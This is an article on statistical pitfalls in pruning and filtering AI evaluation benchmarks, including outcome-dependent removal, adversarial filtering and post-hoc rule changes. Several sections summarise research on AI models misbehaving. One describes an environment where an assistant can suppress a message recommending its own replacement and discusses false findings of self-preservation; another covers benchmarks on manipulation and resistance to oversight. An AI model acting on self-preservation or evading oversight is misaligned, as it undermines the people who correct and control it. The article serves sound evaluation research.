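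BestRand also stayed accurate when the reference models were weak and the held-out models were strong, with an error of 1.7 points, compared with 2.0 for a random draw and 2.5 for tinyBenchmarks. This fits the explanation above, since a plain average doesn't rely on a learned relationship that could fail on a stronger model.

Part of BestRand's lead over tinyBenchmarks comes from the main experiments giving every method only five reference models. With hundreds of them, the best alternatives caught up. To keep 20% of a benchmark, BestRand also has to run five probe models on 80% of it, which takes as much computation as four full evaluations. If nobody has run the probe models before, the pruned benchmark saves that much computation only after a designer has tested five new models on it.

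### An agent that keeps changing

Developers often evaluate many versions of one system, and results from earlier versions should be good predictors of results from later ones. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* studied an analytics agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. Its developers test it on 519 questions, which takes about three hours per run. The study used 287 runs from the first 28 days to choose questions and fit models, then tested both on 287 runs from the next 24 days. Splitting the runs by date is closer to real use than splitting them at random.

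The average errors, in percentage points, were:

| Method | 100 questions | 200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random subset | 2.94 | 1.79 |
| Fixed subset chosen by difficulty | 2.65 | 1.40 |
| Adaptive testing, one ability | 2.92 | 1.37 |
| Adaptive testing, several abilities | 1.97 | 1.03 |

The fixed subset takes one question from each band of difficulty and weights it by the size of the band. (The figures in the table also blend in predictions from an item response model, as tinyBenchmarks does.) *Adaptive testing* picks each question based on the answers so far, so different runs can get different questions. When it estimates several abilities instead of one, it does clearly better than a random subset, even at 100 questions. At 300 questions, its rank correlation with the full results was 0.992.

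The developers nevertheless chose the fixed subset because it was simpler to operate. According to the study, it also worked for five other families of agents without refitting, and a single day of past runs was enough to build it. Choosing questions by clustering, as anchor points and tinyBenchmarks do, was worse than choosing them at random once there were 200 or more. The study suggests that runs of one agent contain too few distinct patterns of results to form useful clusters.

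In *caching*, the evaluator skips questions whose results rarely change and fills in the usual result. This is a broader version of entering zeros for quiet scenarios. With 69% of the questions run, caching missed the full score by 1.54 points, compared with 0.93 for a random subset of about the same size.

A likely reason is rounding. If a question passes in 80% of recent runs, caching records a full pass, which is 20 points too high on average. When more of the skipped questions usually pass than usually fail, these errors raise every run's score. Caching also misses any change in the agent that affects the skipped questions. The runs share much of this error, so caching still ranked them very well, with a correlation of 0.996 at 79% of the questions. Entering zeros for quiet scenarios is safer if the evaluator does this only where misbehaviour is close to zero.

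Even the smallest of these errors are large for some purposes. Developers testing whether a new prompt raises the pass rate by one point are looking for an effect about as large as the average error at 200 questions. In a behavioural benchmark where models misbehave in 2% of scenarios, an error of one point would be half the misbehaviour rate.

### Why the good and bad results are compatible

The favourable results mostly come from tests in which the held-out models resemble the reference models. A random split of one leaderboard puts closely related models in both groups, and successive versions of one agent are even more alike. Regression did poorly in tests where the held-out models were all stronger than the reference models.

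Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation directly. They measured how often two models succeed and fail on the same questions, beyond what their scores alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models that each get 80% right would agree on 68% of questions by chance (64% where both are right and 4% where both are wrong). If they agree on 84%, their similarity is 0.5. For almost every method except plain random sampling, the error tended to be larger for models that were less similar to the reference models.

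This also explains why a model from a new family can be easy to predict, while a stronger model can be hard to predict. A new developer's model of ordinary strength tends to pass and fail the same questions as the reference models, whereas a stronger model passes questions they failed. A method that learns the reference models' pattern of passes and failures reduces the error when a new model fits that pattern and increases it when the model does not. The plain average of a random subset does not use the pattern, so its accuracy is modest but stable.

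The size of the subset accounts for other differences. A random sample of 50 questions from a set of 10,000 gives a very noisy estimate, and careful selection can reduce that noise. With 1,500 questions from MMLU, or 200 of 519, a random subset is already fairly accurate, so careful selection helps less.

### What a match with the full benchmark leaves open

All of these tests use the full score as the ground truth. In the example suite, three anchor points reproduced both models' rates exactly, but the one that represents A's failures has a weight of 30% only because of the 20 near-copies. If the copies should count as one scenario, the full suite's ranking is wrong, and the three anchor points reproduce that error. Similarly, a subset that perfectly matched the old version of FrontierMath would have reproduced scores based on a faulty answer key.

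A good match also doesn't show that the full benchmark resembles the situations in which people will use a model. For example, the company's own analysts wrote the 519 questions for the analytics agent. A subset can estimate the pass rate on those questions to within a percentage point even if users ask about different things.

Researchers who study recommender systems often delete users with few recorded interactions. *Dataset Pruning in RecSys and ML* (2025) found that traditional algorithms scored higher when both the training and test data left these users out, but most of the advantage disappeared when the test data included them again. The pruned test had measured how well the algorithms serve active users, for whom recommendations are easier. Comparing a small sample of the pruned test data with all of it would not have revealed this, because both leave out the same users.

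## Removing scenarios because of how the measured models behaved

The experiments on pruned benchmarks used some models to choose the scenarios and other models to test the choice. Evaluators of behaviour often use the same model for both. They run the model, drop the scenarios in which nothing happened, and report how often it misbehaved in the rest. This is *outcome-dependent removal*, because evaluators use the results they report to choose which scenarios to keep.

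Removing scenarios that truly elicit little or no misbehaviour also raises the misbehaviour rate, but a second set of runs on the remaining scenarios would give the same raised rate. Removing scenarios because of how the models behaved in the first set of runs adds an error that would disappear in a second set, because which scenarios remain depends partly on chance.

### Five runs per scenario

Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time in each of 100 scenarios, and an evaluator runs each scenario five times. The chance of five clean runs is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so about 59 scenarios show no misbehaviour even though they are as risky as the others. If the evaluator drops them, the remaining 41 or so scenarios contain all of the roughly 50 observed cases in only 205 runs, which raises the observed rate to about 24%. If the evaluator ran the same 41 scenarios again, the rate would return to about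 10%.

This return is called *regression to the mean*. When someone selects cases that scored high on a noisy measurement, those cases tend to score closer to the average the next time, because the luck that raised their first scores does not repeat.

If the true rate is p and each scenario has n runs, the observed rate after this removal is

p / (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

| Runs per scenario | Scenarios kept, true rate 10% | Observed rate | Scenarios kept, true rate 1% | Observed rate |
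|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| 5 | 41 | 24.4% | 5 | 20.4% |
| 20 | 88 | 11.4% | 18 | 5.5% |
| 50 | 99 | 10.1% | 39 | 2.5% |

Removing scenarios in which no misbehaviour was observed inflates the measured rate of rare misbehaviour the most. With five runs per scenario, every remaining scenario has an observed rate of at least 20%, so a behaviour that occurs once in 100 runs looks 20 times as common as it is.

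The removal can also create a false difference between models. Suppose evaluators choose which scenarios to keep using only model A's runs, and model B has the same tendencies as A. B misbehaves in about 10% of its runs on the 41 scenarios, compared with 24.4% for A. The standard error of the paired difference is about 2.6 points, so the false gap would be highly statistically significant in an ordinary test. If B is a safety-trained version of A, the training would appear to have cut misbehaviour by more than half, even though it had no effect.

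*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, a guide for authors and reviewers of scientific papers, has a similar example from biology. Researchers find that a treatment doesn't change the average activity of a group of neurons. They then sort the neurons by their pre-treatment activity, and the ones that started low seem to respond to the treatment.

The false gap disappears if the evaluator keeps every scenario in which either model misbehaved at least once. About 65 scenarios then remain, and both models have an observed rate of 15.4%. This selection still inflates both rates, and it would inflate any real gap between the models by the same factor.

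A suite is likely to contain both scenarios where a model never misbehaves and scenarios where it sometimes does but happened not to in the runs measured. Suppose a model never misbehaves in 50 scenarios and misbehaves 20% of the time in the other 50, so its true rate across the suite is 10%. If the evaluator runs each scenario five times and drops those with no misbehavior, about 34 of the risky scenarios remain, with an observed rate of 29.7%. Fresh runs of the remaining scenarios would remove the effect of luck and lower the rate to about 20%. It would still be above 10% because the scenarios where the model never misbehaves were dropped.

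### Circular analysis

Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, call this error *circular analysis* or *double dipping*, which means using the same data to select what to analyse and then to analyse it. The error is tempting in brain imaging because a scan typically covers about 100,000 locations and researchers want to look closely at the few that respond. Of 134 functional MRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008, 42% contained at least one such analysis. Kriegeskorte and colleagues don't conclude that all of these papers were wrong, since a paper's main claim may not have depended on the circular analysis, or the distortion may have been small.

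To show that the bias can also be large, they applied a common type of analysis to random numbers. They first used all the data to find locations whose activity differed between conditions. Then they split the data in half and tested whether activity patterns in one half could identify the conditions in the other. The patterns did so more than 90% of the time, although the expected rate for random data was 50%. Splitting the data did not prevent the bias because both halves had already influenced the choice of locations.

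A second test shows that a strict selection threshold doesn't solve the problem. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that responds equally to conditions A and B and not at all to D. They selected locations by the difference between A and D, correcting properly for multiple tests, and then compared A with B in the same data. The response to A appeared significantly stronger than the response to B in 20 of 100 simulations, when a correct test would give about five. Someone evaluating an AI model would make the same mistake if they chose the scenarios in which a threat produced more misbehaviour than a neutral prompt, and then used the same runs to claim that threats produce more misbehaviour than deadlines.

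Selection is harmless if the criterion is statistically independent of the reported result when there is no real effect. Removing every scenario whose simulated email server fails to start usually meets this condition. Selecting scenarios by the combined misbehaviour rate of two models, A and B, and then comparing the models doesn't always meet it. If B has fewer runs than A, its rates are noisier, so the scenarios with the highest combined rates will tend to be those in which B misbehaved by chance.

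The distortion is worst when real differences are small. *Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026) simulated picking the best of several candidates. Ordinary 90% confidence intervals for the winner contained its true value 89% of the time when the signal was strong, but less than 1% of the time when there was no signal.

### Environments that show no misbehaviour at first

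Designers of behavioural tests may also start with a scenario in which no model misbehaves and rewrite it until one does. They discard each earlier version because of how models behaved in it, so this too is outcome-dependent removal, though the discarded versions are rarely counted.

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) is unusually open about this problem. The pre-registered study at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, examined what makes models take actions that violate norms or people's intentions (*unsanctioned behaviour*). The researchers typically saw no such behaviour in the first versions of their test environments, so they had to modify the environments to have anything to study. Some needed only a couple of changes, while others needed major rewriting or about a dozen attempts.

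The final study had 11 environments. In one, an assistant that sorts Slack messages for a chief executive can suppress a message recommending that the company stop using the assistant. The researchers varied 12 factors. They call six of them strategic, including whether the model's goals conflict with the company's, whether the model is threatened with replacement, and whether the unsanctioned action would work. The other six included instructions about acting independently, the date, and the amount of irrelevant material.

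They collected 628,653 samples from 23 models, choosing the value of each factor at random and independently of the others. A language model judged whether each sample contained the unsanctioned behaviour. They then fitted a regression of the form

log-odds of unsanctioned behaviour = b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

Here b reflects how prone a model is to misbehave in a given environment, and each c is the effect of one factor F. The strategic factors accounted for slightly more than half of what the 12 factors explained. Stated goals and goal conflicts were the most consistent strategic factors. When they had a clear effect, they increased unsanctioned behaviour in 92% of cases. More capable models were more sensitive to goal conflicts, though models varied a lot.

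### A false finding of self-preservation

Järviniemi and colleagues explain how rewriting could have produced a false result. A researcher builds an environment in which a company plans to shut a model down, and the model behaves well. The researcher keeps changing the environment until the model misbehaves, then removes the threat and changes nothing else. The model misbehaves less, and the researcher concludes that it was protecting itself. But a drop would be likely even if the threat had no effect, because the researcher chose the version with the threat for its unusually high rate of misbehavior.

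A hypothetical example shows how large the drop could be. Suppose the model misbehaves 2% of the time with any wording, with or without the threat. The researcher tries 12 wordings with the threat, runs each 20 times, and keeps the one with the most misbehaviour. On average, that wording will have an observed rate of about 8%. The researcher then does new runs without the threat and observes a rate of about 2%, so the threat seems to quadruple misbehaviour.

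Running each wording thousands of times would remove this error but not a related one. Models can be sensitive to small details of a prompt, so the wording that produced the most misbehaviour may really have a higher rate, but only because of its exact phrasing. Almost any later edit could then lower the rate, whether it removes the threat or changes the name of the company, so a drop after removing the threat would not show that the model misbehaved in order to survive.

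As a precaution, the team tested each change to an environment on randomly chosen combinations of the factors, not only on the combination most likely to cause misbehaviour. They also chose the models for these tests at random, so that the changes would not target one model's weaknesses.

The regression formula helps explain the first precaution. A change that makes misbehaviour more likely under all combinations raises b without changing the factors' effects, whereas a change that works only together with a threat makes the threat's effect look larger. Testing on random combinations favours the first kind of change. Studying contrasts instead of levels also helps, because the overall rate in a modified environment means little, but the effect of a factor may stay the same.

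### What the precautions leave unsolved

Järviniemi and colleagues still optimised the environments to produce unsanctioned behaviour, and they say it's unclear how well the results apply to more natural situations. They also find it hard to assess how well the precautions worked, and some models produced text suggesting that the situation might be a test.

Some circularity remains because they didn't give all the values of a factor the same probability. To see more misbehaviour, they included a goal conflict in 75% of samples, some kind of threat in 75%, and in 85% an unsanctioned action that would succeed. The common combinations therefore had more influence on which changes the team kept. They acknowledge that this tends to make models look too well behaved in the rarer conditions, but they don't consider it a major limitation.

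The direction of this bias matters for reading the results. It would exaggerate the effect of goal conflicts, which is one of the study's largest. It would also exaggerate the effect of whether an action would succeed, yet that effect was small, so the bias can't explain the small result. (A better explanation might be that the models didn't notice, since the environments often discussed conflicts over several paragraphs but mentioned the chances of success more subtly.)

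Even after all the changes, many models behaved well. The published counts contain no unsanctioned behaviour in 74 of the 253 combinations of model and environment, and GPT-5 had none in ten of the 11 environments. The researchers kept these combinations, but they sampled some combinations more often than others to get the most information from their budget. Uneven sampling can also distort a simple average, and Kriegeskorte and colleagues treat weighting as a form of selection. GPT-5 misbehaved in 9% of its samples, but almost 30% of its samples came from the one environment in which it misbehaved. If each environment counted equally, its rate would be 2.7%. For analyses that combine models, the researchers reweighted the data so that each model counted equally.

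One figure, which shows how much of each model's behaviour the strategic factors explain relative to one another, omits six of the 23 models. A model was left out if there was more than a 5% chance that one of its fitted regressions did no better than a regression without any factors. For such a model, the result would mostly have reflected the statistical assumptions. The exclusion is reasonable, but it depends on the outcomes, so the figure describes only models whose behaviour clearly responded to the factors. The analyses of trends in capability include all 23 models.

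Two other data losses are less worrying. The team dropped three pre-registered models because they were too expensive, and a model's price doesn't depend on how it behaves in the tests. About 6% of samples also failed to finish. This would bias the results if misbehaving models crashed the environment more often, so the researchers checked the error messages and found that over 95% of the failures came from outside infrastructure.

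### Filtering against a strong model

Designers of capability benchmarks have long used a deliberate form of outcome-dependent removal called *adversarial filtering*. They choose an existing model as the adversary and delete the questions that are easy for it, to make the test harder. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied the other effects of this filtering in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. Their models are far weaker than current ones, but the study is still useful because they repeated the filtering with 18 different adversaries.

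They adapted a method called AFLite, which works in three steps:

1. Train the adversary on a small part of the training data and record how it represents each question internally.
2. Train many simple classifiers on random portions of these representations, and have them predict the answers to questions they have not seen.
3. Delete the questions that most of the classifiers get right, then repeat with the remaining ones until a round removes very few.

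The researchers filtered four datasets, two about whether one sentence follows from another and two about commonsense reasoning. Stronger adversaries generally produced harder tests. On MNLI, one of the sentence datasets, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%. Guessing would score about 33%.

The models' ranking changed with the choice of adversary, especially on the two sentence datasets. Phang and colleagues point out that some of this instability is noise. When all models score between 35% and 45%, a few questions can move a model several places.

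Another part is a penalty for resembling the adversary. When the tested model and the adversary came from the same pretrained model, the tested model usually fell several places and never rose, though the weakest models had no room to fall. The researchers saw signs of the same penalty in two datasets of questions that people had written to fool a particular model, but there were too few such datasets for a firm conclusion. On two parts of one dataset, the targeted model scored well below chance.

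Rerunning the models would not remove this penalty. Phang and colleagues had trained the tested models separately from the adversaries, and those related to the adversaries still did worse. The filter here finds lasting weaknesses, while scenarios in the five-run example stayed by chance. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, with the same results in every run, and their failures are unrelated. If a designer keeps only the 20 questions that the first model fails, that model will score 0% on them in every run, and the second will score about 80%.

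Adversarial filtering also tends to keep questions whose answers are disputed. Five people had labelled each question in the two sentence datasets, and at least three had to agree. They agreed less often on the questions that filtering kept, and agreement was lower with stronger adversaries. Some of these questions may be hard, others ambiguous or mislabelled. Phang and colleagues suggest that disputed questions can be valuable if the scoring takes the disagreement into account, but ordinary accuracy treats the majority's answer as correct. They add that filtering with several adversaries at once might spread the penalty more fairly but would not resolve the disputed labels.

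Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, a study by the evaluation organisation METR, note that benchmark designers often select tasks that current models struggle with, which biases comparisons with humans. They name two well-known benchmarks that designers filtered against the best models of the time, HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam (a collection of very hard questions). The designers removed questions because those models could answer them, but removed none because humans could, so models start with artificially low scores.

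This also complicates measuring progress, because a new model can score better than the adversaries by being more capable or by having different weaknesses, and the size of the second effect is unknown. Kwa and colleagues avoided the problem in their own suite of 66 very short software tasks by writing all the tasks before seeing any AI attempts.

### What counts as appropriate difficulty

A quality check can depend on the models' results even if nobody describes it that way. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) built 904 scenarios about honesty, manipulation, resistance to oversight and similar matters, and tested 24 models on them. Before inclusion, human reviewers filtered all the machine-generated scenarios for realism, a match with the intended behaviour, and "appropriate difficulty".

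Petrova and Burden don't define appropriate difficulty or say whether the reviewers looked at any model's results. If the reviewers judged difficulty from the text alone, the filter didn't depend on those results, although it may still have changed the mix of scenarios. If they discarded scenarios that a trial model handled well, the scores of that model and related models are probably too low. Some scenarios also came from an automated tool that probes models for worrying behaviour, so the scores of the models it probed may also be biased.

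The results are some evidence against strictly filtering scenarios by their outcomes. Several behaviours had average scores above 4.5 out of 5, and in 27 scenarios all 24 models got the same score. Petrova and Burden excluded those 27 scenarios from an analysis of whether models that do well on one behaviour also do well on others. This didn't affect the correlations, because it shifted and stretched every model's average for a behaviour in the same way.

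They also plan to add scenarios in areas where models remain weak. This will make the benchmark more useful for finding problems, but it will tend to lower the average score even if no model changes, so averages from the old and new versions won't be comparable.

### When selecting for failures is legitimate

An evaluator who wants to show that a failure can occur may search for it in any way, because one genuine case is enough, no matter how many scenarios the evaluator discarded first. Järviniemi and colleagues accept this practice as part of *red-teaming*, the deliberate search for ways to make a system fail. Such a search can't show how often the failure occurs, or why.

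Keeping only the scenarios where a model appeared to fail also keeps scoring errors, so someone has to read the remaining transcripts to check that the failures are genuine. Suppose a model never misbehaves in 100 scenarios, but the automated judge wrongly flags 1% of runs. If each scenario is run five times, about five runs will be flagged. An evaluator who drops every scenario without a flagged run will report a misbehaviour rate of about 20%, when the true rate is zero.

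In the five-run example, the claim "the model misbehaved in 24% of runs" is misleading. It would be accurate to write "We tried 100 scenarios five times each and saw misbehaviour at least once in 41", and adding that misbehaviour occurred in 50 of the 500 runs lets readers calculate the 10% rate.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that researchers could also study milder or more ambiguous behaviour, which occurs often enough that they don't have to search for it. Each case would be weaker evidence of dangerous motives, but researchers could compare many cases and test different explanations.

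A collection of past failures is also useful for checking whether a developer has fixed them. The comparison should use fresh runs of the old model, because the scenarios were chosen for its failures and its original results overstate how often it fails them. Even then, a new model may do better only because it fails in other scenarios, so the improvement applies to those failures and doesn't show that the model misbehaves less in general.

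## Changing the removal rule after seeing results

*Post-hoc revision* means changing the removal rule after seeing results that the change affects. Nobody can calculate the resulting bias, because it depends on what the evaluator would have done if the results had been different. A rule set in advance can also use the results to decide which scenarios to keep, for example by dropping every scenario in which no model misbehaved. But that rule would have applied whatever the results were, so a reader can work out its effect, as in the five-run example.

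A removal rule can bias a comparison even if it doesn't depend on how the models behaved. For example, merging scenarios with similar wording biases the comparison if the evaluator adopts that rule because it makes a favoured model look better.

### Four defensible rules

The designer of the example suite could reasonably drop the 40 quiet scenarios, merge the 20 near-copies into one, do both, or do neither.

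| Rule | Scenarios left | A's rate | B's rate | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all | 100 | 30% | 20% | +10 points |
| Drop quiet scenarios | 60 | 50% | 33.3% | +16.7 points |
| Merge copies | 81 | 13.6% | 24.7% | −11.1 points |
| Do both | 41 | 26.8% | 48.8% | −22.0 points |

Two of the rules make A look worse and two make B look worse. If B is A after safety training, its developer could use one defensible rule to report that the training cut misbehaviour by a third, and a critic could use another defensible rule on the same runs to report that it raised misbehaviour by 82%.

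Merging the copies is the only change that affects which model looks worse. Dropping the quiet scenarios widens the existing gap between the models, so it will tempt anyone who wants a more striking result, whichever model they favour.

None of the four gaps is strong evidence that A and B differ. If the scenarios are treated as independent and A and B never misbehave in the same varied scenario, the gap is about 1.4 standard errors under the first two rules and 1.6 to 1.7 under the others, below the usual significance cutoff of about two. The designer could have seen this from a significance test, but not from a table that shows only rates or ranks.

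### How honest evaluators end up here

An evaluator can make this mistake without trying several rules or favouring either model. Gelman and Loken argue in *The garden of forking paths* (2013) that researchers can have a multiple-comparisons problem even if they run only one analysis, because its details may depend on the data.

Suppose an evaluator runs the example suite and then notices that 20 of A's 30 failures come from copies of one situation. She merges the copies and reports that B is worse. She has a good reason for merging them, but if both models had behaved well in those 20 scenarios, she might never have noticed that they were copies. Her choice of rule therefore depended on the results, even though she tried only one rule.

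Decisions about what to exclude are a common source of this problem. In *Questions about too good to be true*, Gelman (2014) lists rules for including and excluding cases among the choices that researchers can make in light of the data, whether or not they are "mining" it. In *People are missing the point on Wansink* (2018), he worries that if the problem is treated as a form of cheating, researchers who know they haven't cheated may conclude that their methods are fine.

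### How much several looks can distort

If two models don't differ, a test at the 5% level will still find a difference one time in 20. With ten independent tests, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

Different removal rules applied to one suite give correlated results, because they keep many of the same scenarios. If every pair of the ten results had a correlation of 0.9, the chance of a false finding would be about 13%. *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (Rubin, 2024) discusses a simulation with three overlapping tests, one on each of two related measures and one on their average. The chance of a false finding was 9.5%, compared with 14.3% for three independent tests. The four rules for the example suite are closer to two tests than to four, because dropping the quiet scenarios hardly changes the number of standard errors between A and B.

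Choosing among rules also exaggerates differences between models. Suppose two models behave equally well and each rule's estimate of the gap has a standard error of seven points. An evaluator who picks the most favourable of ten independent estimates will report an advantage of about 11 points on average. If the estimates have a correlation of 0.9, the average false advantage is about 3.4 points.

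### Thirteen methods and 288 rankings

Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, examined how far such choices can move the ranking in a real benchmark. They took an existing comparison of 13 statistical methods for predicting the survival of cancer patients. It used 18 data sets, which play the same role as scenarios in an AI benchmark. They then varied four choices:

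- which data sets to include (all 18, or one of eight subsets with high or low values of a characteristic such as the number of patients);
- which of two performance measures to use;
- which of four ways to use to fill in results when a method failed to run;
- which of four ways to use to combine results across data sets, such as the mean or the number of first places.

These options give 288 combinations. Eight of the 13 methods came first in at least one of them, and another four got as high as second. The remaining method, a baseline that ignores all information about the individual patient, got as high as third. Ten methods came last or tied for last at least once.

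An honest researcher wouldn't try all 288 combinations in search of a good result, so Nießl and colleagues also simulated a more realistic process. For each method, they made one choice at a time and kept the option that ranked the method highest. They began with choices that seem minor, such as how to fill in missing results, and changed the data sets last. For eight of the 13 methods, this process found the best rank that any of the 288 combinations could give. Eleven methods needed no more than two changes.

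The performance measure and the data sets had the most influence. The subsets in the main analysis contained only eight to ten data sets, so the researchers also tried random selections of one to 17. The rankings varied more with fewer data sets. An evaluator who has already removed much of a benchmark can therefore change its ranking more easily with one further revision.

These results come from a single benchmark in which many methods performed almost equally well and their performance varied widely between data sets. Nießl and colleagues acknowledge that ranks exaggerate small differences. Some stability also remained, since one method came first or second in about half of the combinations. The study measures how much freedom researchers have, but not how often they misuse it. Readers of a benchmark paper usually can't detect misuse because they can't tell whether its authors made their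 choices before or after seeing the results.

### Time Horizon 1.1

In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a revision of its widely cited measure of AI progress. A model's *time horizon* is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. METR had already published estimates based on 170 tasks. It removed 15 of these, updated 53 and added 73 new ones, for a total of 228. The tasks it removed or changed generally had confusing descriptions, scoring errors, or loopholes that let a model score well without doing the work.

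For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time of the horizon fell from 165 days to 131. At the old rate, the horizon would grow 4.6-fold in a year, and at the new rate almost sevenfold. The trend became steeper because the estimates for older models fell while those for recent models rose.

| Model | Old estimate (minutes) | New estimate (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
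| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it says is natural when updating a pool of tasks without rigid selection criteria. It considers the new suite better overall and worth the slight change in what the suite measures.

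Nothing in METR's account suggests that it chose tasks for their effect on the trend. The new tasks came from an existing collection and passed its quality checks after the original study. But without a fixed rule, METR can't show that it would have chosen the same tasks if the trend had moved the other way.

The new doubling time is just inside the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. This is only partly reassuring, because the interval describes how much the estimate might vary with an entirely new set of tasks and, as METR points out, the two suites overlap substantially. Of the 228 tasks in the new suite, 155 came from the old one, with 102 of those unchanged.

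These figures don't show what effect removing the 15 tasks had, because METR also added and updated tasks in the same release and gives no estimate for the old suite without those 15. It also re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models, so the two trends since 2023 use slightly different sets of models.

METR also moved to new software for running the tasks, which could itself have changed the results. It tested this separately by running five models on the old tasks with both systems. GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes with the old software and 6.0 with the new, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. On the new tasks, three models had very similar horizons with either system. METR attributes a relatively small share of the changes to the software and most of them to the revised tasks and random noise.

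In March 2026, METR published an analysis that isolates the effect of removing tasks. Of the 228 tasks, 34 have public descriptions and solutions, which a model might have seen in training. Removing these tasks changed most models' horizons by only 5–10%, but it cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from almost 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. The drop came almost entirely from a few public research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did much better than Opus 4.5. METR considers using only private tasks a reasonable alternative, so two defensible rules give very different horizons for the same model.

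The March analysis also describes a correction unrelated to the choice of tasks. METR's software had made the curve relating task length to success slightly too shallow, and fixing this lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The January figures above predate the correction.

### An excluded model and a restored scenario

Lee and Park (2026) are unusually frank in *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* about an exclusion that depended partly on results. They tested whether models decide more consistently if a prompt makes them first separate facts, assumptions and emotional signals. In one experiment, they fed a model's earlier structured answer back to it and measured how often the model changed its decision.

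Lee and Park collected data from 13 recent models but left GPT-4.1 mini out of the main analysis. Two of their reasons came from outside the experiment. OpenAI had announced two days before data collection began that it would retire the model, and users were reporting that it followed instructions less well than before. Lee and Park say that they documented these reasons before inspecting the data.

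Afterwards, they also justified removing GPT-4.1 mini on the grounds that it was the only model that changed its decisions more often when it saw its earlier answer. They also checked that removing it didn't reverse any main finding. They call both criteria "explicitly outcome-dependent", say that they did not pre-register the procedure, and report results for 12 and for 13 models.

Feeding back the earlier answer reduced the average rate of changed decisions across 12 models from 38.5% to 6.9%, a fall of 82%. The rate for GPT-4.1 mini, which was excluded, rose from 23.1% to 28.1%. Including it in a simple average would make the fall about 77%, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on the exclusion. However, the paper could then say only that 12 of 13 models improved, rather than all of them.

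Lee and Park wrote ten scenarios but discarded two after a pilot because the models' answers varied too little. They initially excluded a third, S6, because the answers to it also seemed too uniform in the pilot, but they restored it when the full data showed enough variation.

Dropping scenarios with uniform answers probably makes the prompt look more effective, since the prompt can't make answers more consistent when they already agree. If the prompt had no effect on the two dropped scenarios, the average improvement over all ten would be 20% smaller than over the eight that were kept.

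Restoring S6 may have been right, since small pilots can mislead. But the pilot could also have been wrong about the other two scenarios, and those weren't reconsidered. S6 also matters for one of the paper's explanations. In older models, the prompt helped 2.4 times as much in ambiguous scenarios as in the rest, and S6 is one of only three ambiguous scenarios. The paper reports its main results with and without GPT-4.1 mini, but it doesn't do the same for S6.

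### Rubin's objection

Rubin disputes that practices like these usually inflate error rates. He argues that an error rate belongs to the specific claim a researcher makes. The chance of wrongly rejecting a hypothesis is

1 − (1 − α)ᵏ

where α is the error rate of each test and k is the number of tests used to decide about that hypothesis. A researcher who runs 20 tests but bases a claim on only one has k = 1, so the error rate for that claim stays at 5%.

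Rubin compares this to throwing a 20-sided die until it shows an eight. The last throw had a 5% chance of showing an eight, even though the chance of at least one eight in 20 throws is 64%. Similarly, someone who looks for a gender difference in several European countries and reports only the result for France may mislead readers about Europe, but in Rubin's view the claim about France keeps its normal error rate.

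He makes an exception for joint claims, where a significant result on any one of several tests would be enough to support the claim. In that case, k is the number of those tests, and each needs a stricter threshold. He doesn't defend hiding results. He accepts that selective reporting can lead to false theories, but calls the resulting errors theoretical rather than statistical.

His argument applies best to a revision that narrows the claim to one kind of scenario. For example, an evaluator might drop every scenario without email access and then claim only that A misbehaves more than B when they have email access. This claim doesn't cover other situations, and anyone can test it by writing new email scenarios. Readers should still want to know how many kinds of scenario the evaluator examined first. If there were ten, with independent results and a 5% chance of a false difference in each,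 the chance of at least one false difference was about 40%.

Most claims based on benchmarks are broader than the scenarios tested. "B is safer than A" is a claim about the models, even if the evidence is the 41 scenarios left after two changes to a suite. If the evaluator would have made that claim based on the result under any one of the four rules, it works like a joint claim. Rubin would still count only the tests that the report ties to the claim, which is one test if the report gives one final score. His count therefore misses the rules that the evaluator set aside, which readers need to know about to judge the claim.

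The argument is weakest when the results determined which scenarios were kept. Rubin accepts using the same data twice if the second result is independent of the first, but he agrees that it is circular to use one result both to suggest a hypothesis and to support it. An evaluator who keeps the scenarios in which A misbehaved and reports A's misbehavior rate from the same runs has this problem, even if the claim covers only those scenarios, because of regression to the mean. Rubin classes this circularity as a theoretical error, but it still makes the reported rate too high.

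Error rates also concern only whether a difference exists. Under the four rules, A's misbehaviour rate ranges from 13.6% to 50%, and Rubin's argument doesn't help a reader decide which figure to use.

### Repairing a fault and tuning a threshold

Rubin also thinks readers should judge a hypothesis by the reasons for it, regardless of when or why a researcher thought of it. This is good advice about faults when applied to removal rules, but it is less useful for thresholds.

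Evaluators often discover faults only after running models, and keeping a broken scenario because they found the problem late would be foolish. If a coding test calls a function that the task never mentions, anyone can confirm the fault without knowing which models passed, and it is a fault whichever model benefits from the repair. Nießl and colleagues similarly accept changing a performance measure mid-study if the original gives meaningless results and the researchers justify and document the change. METR's correction of its curve was a repair of this kind.

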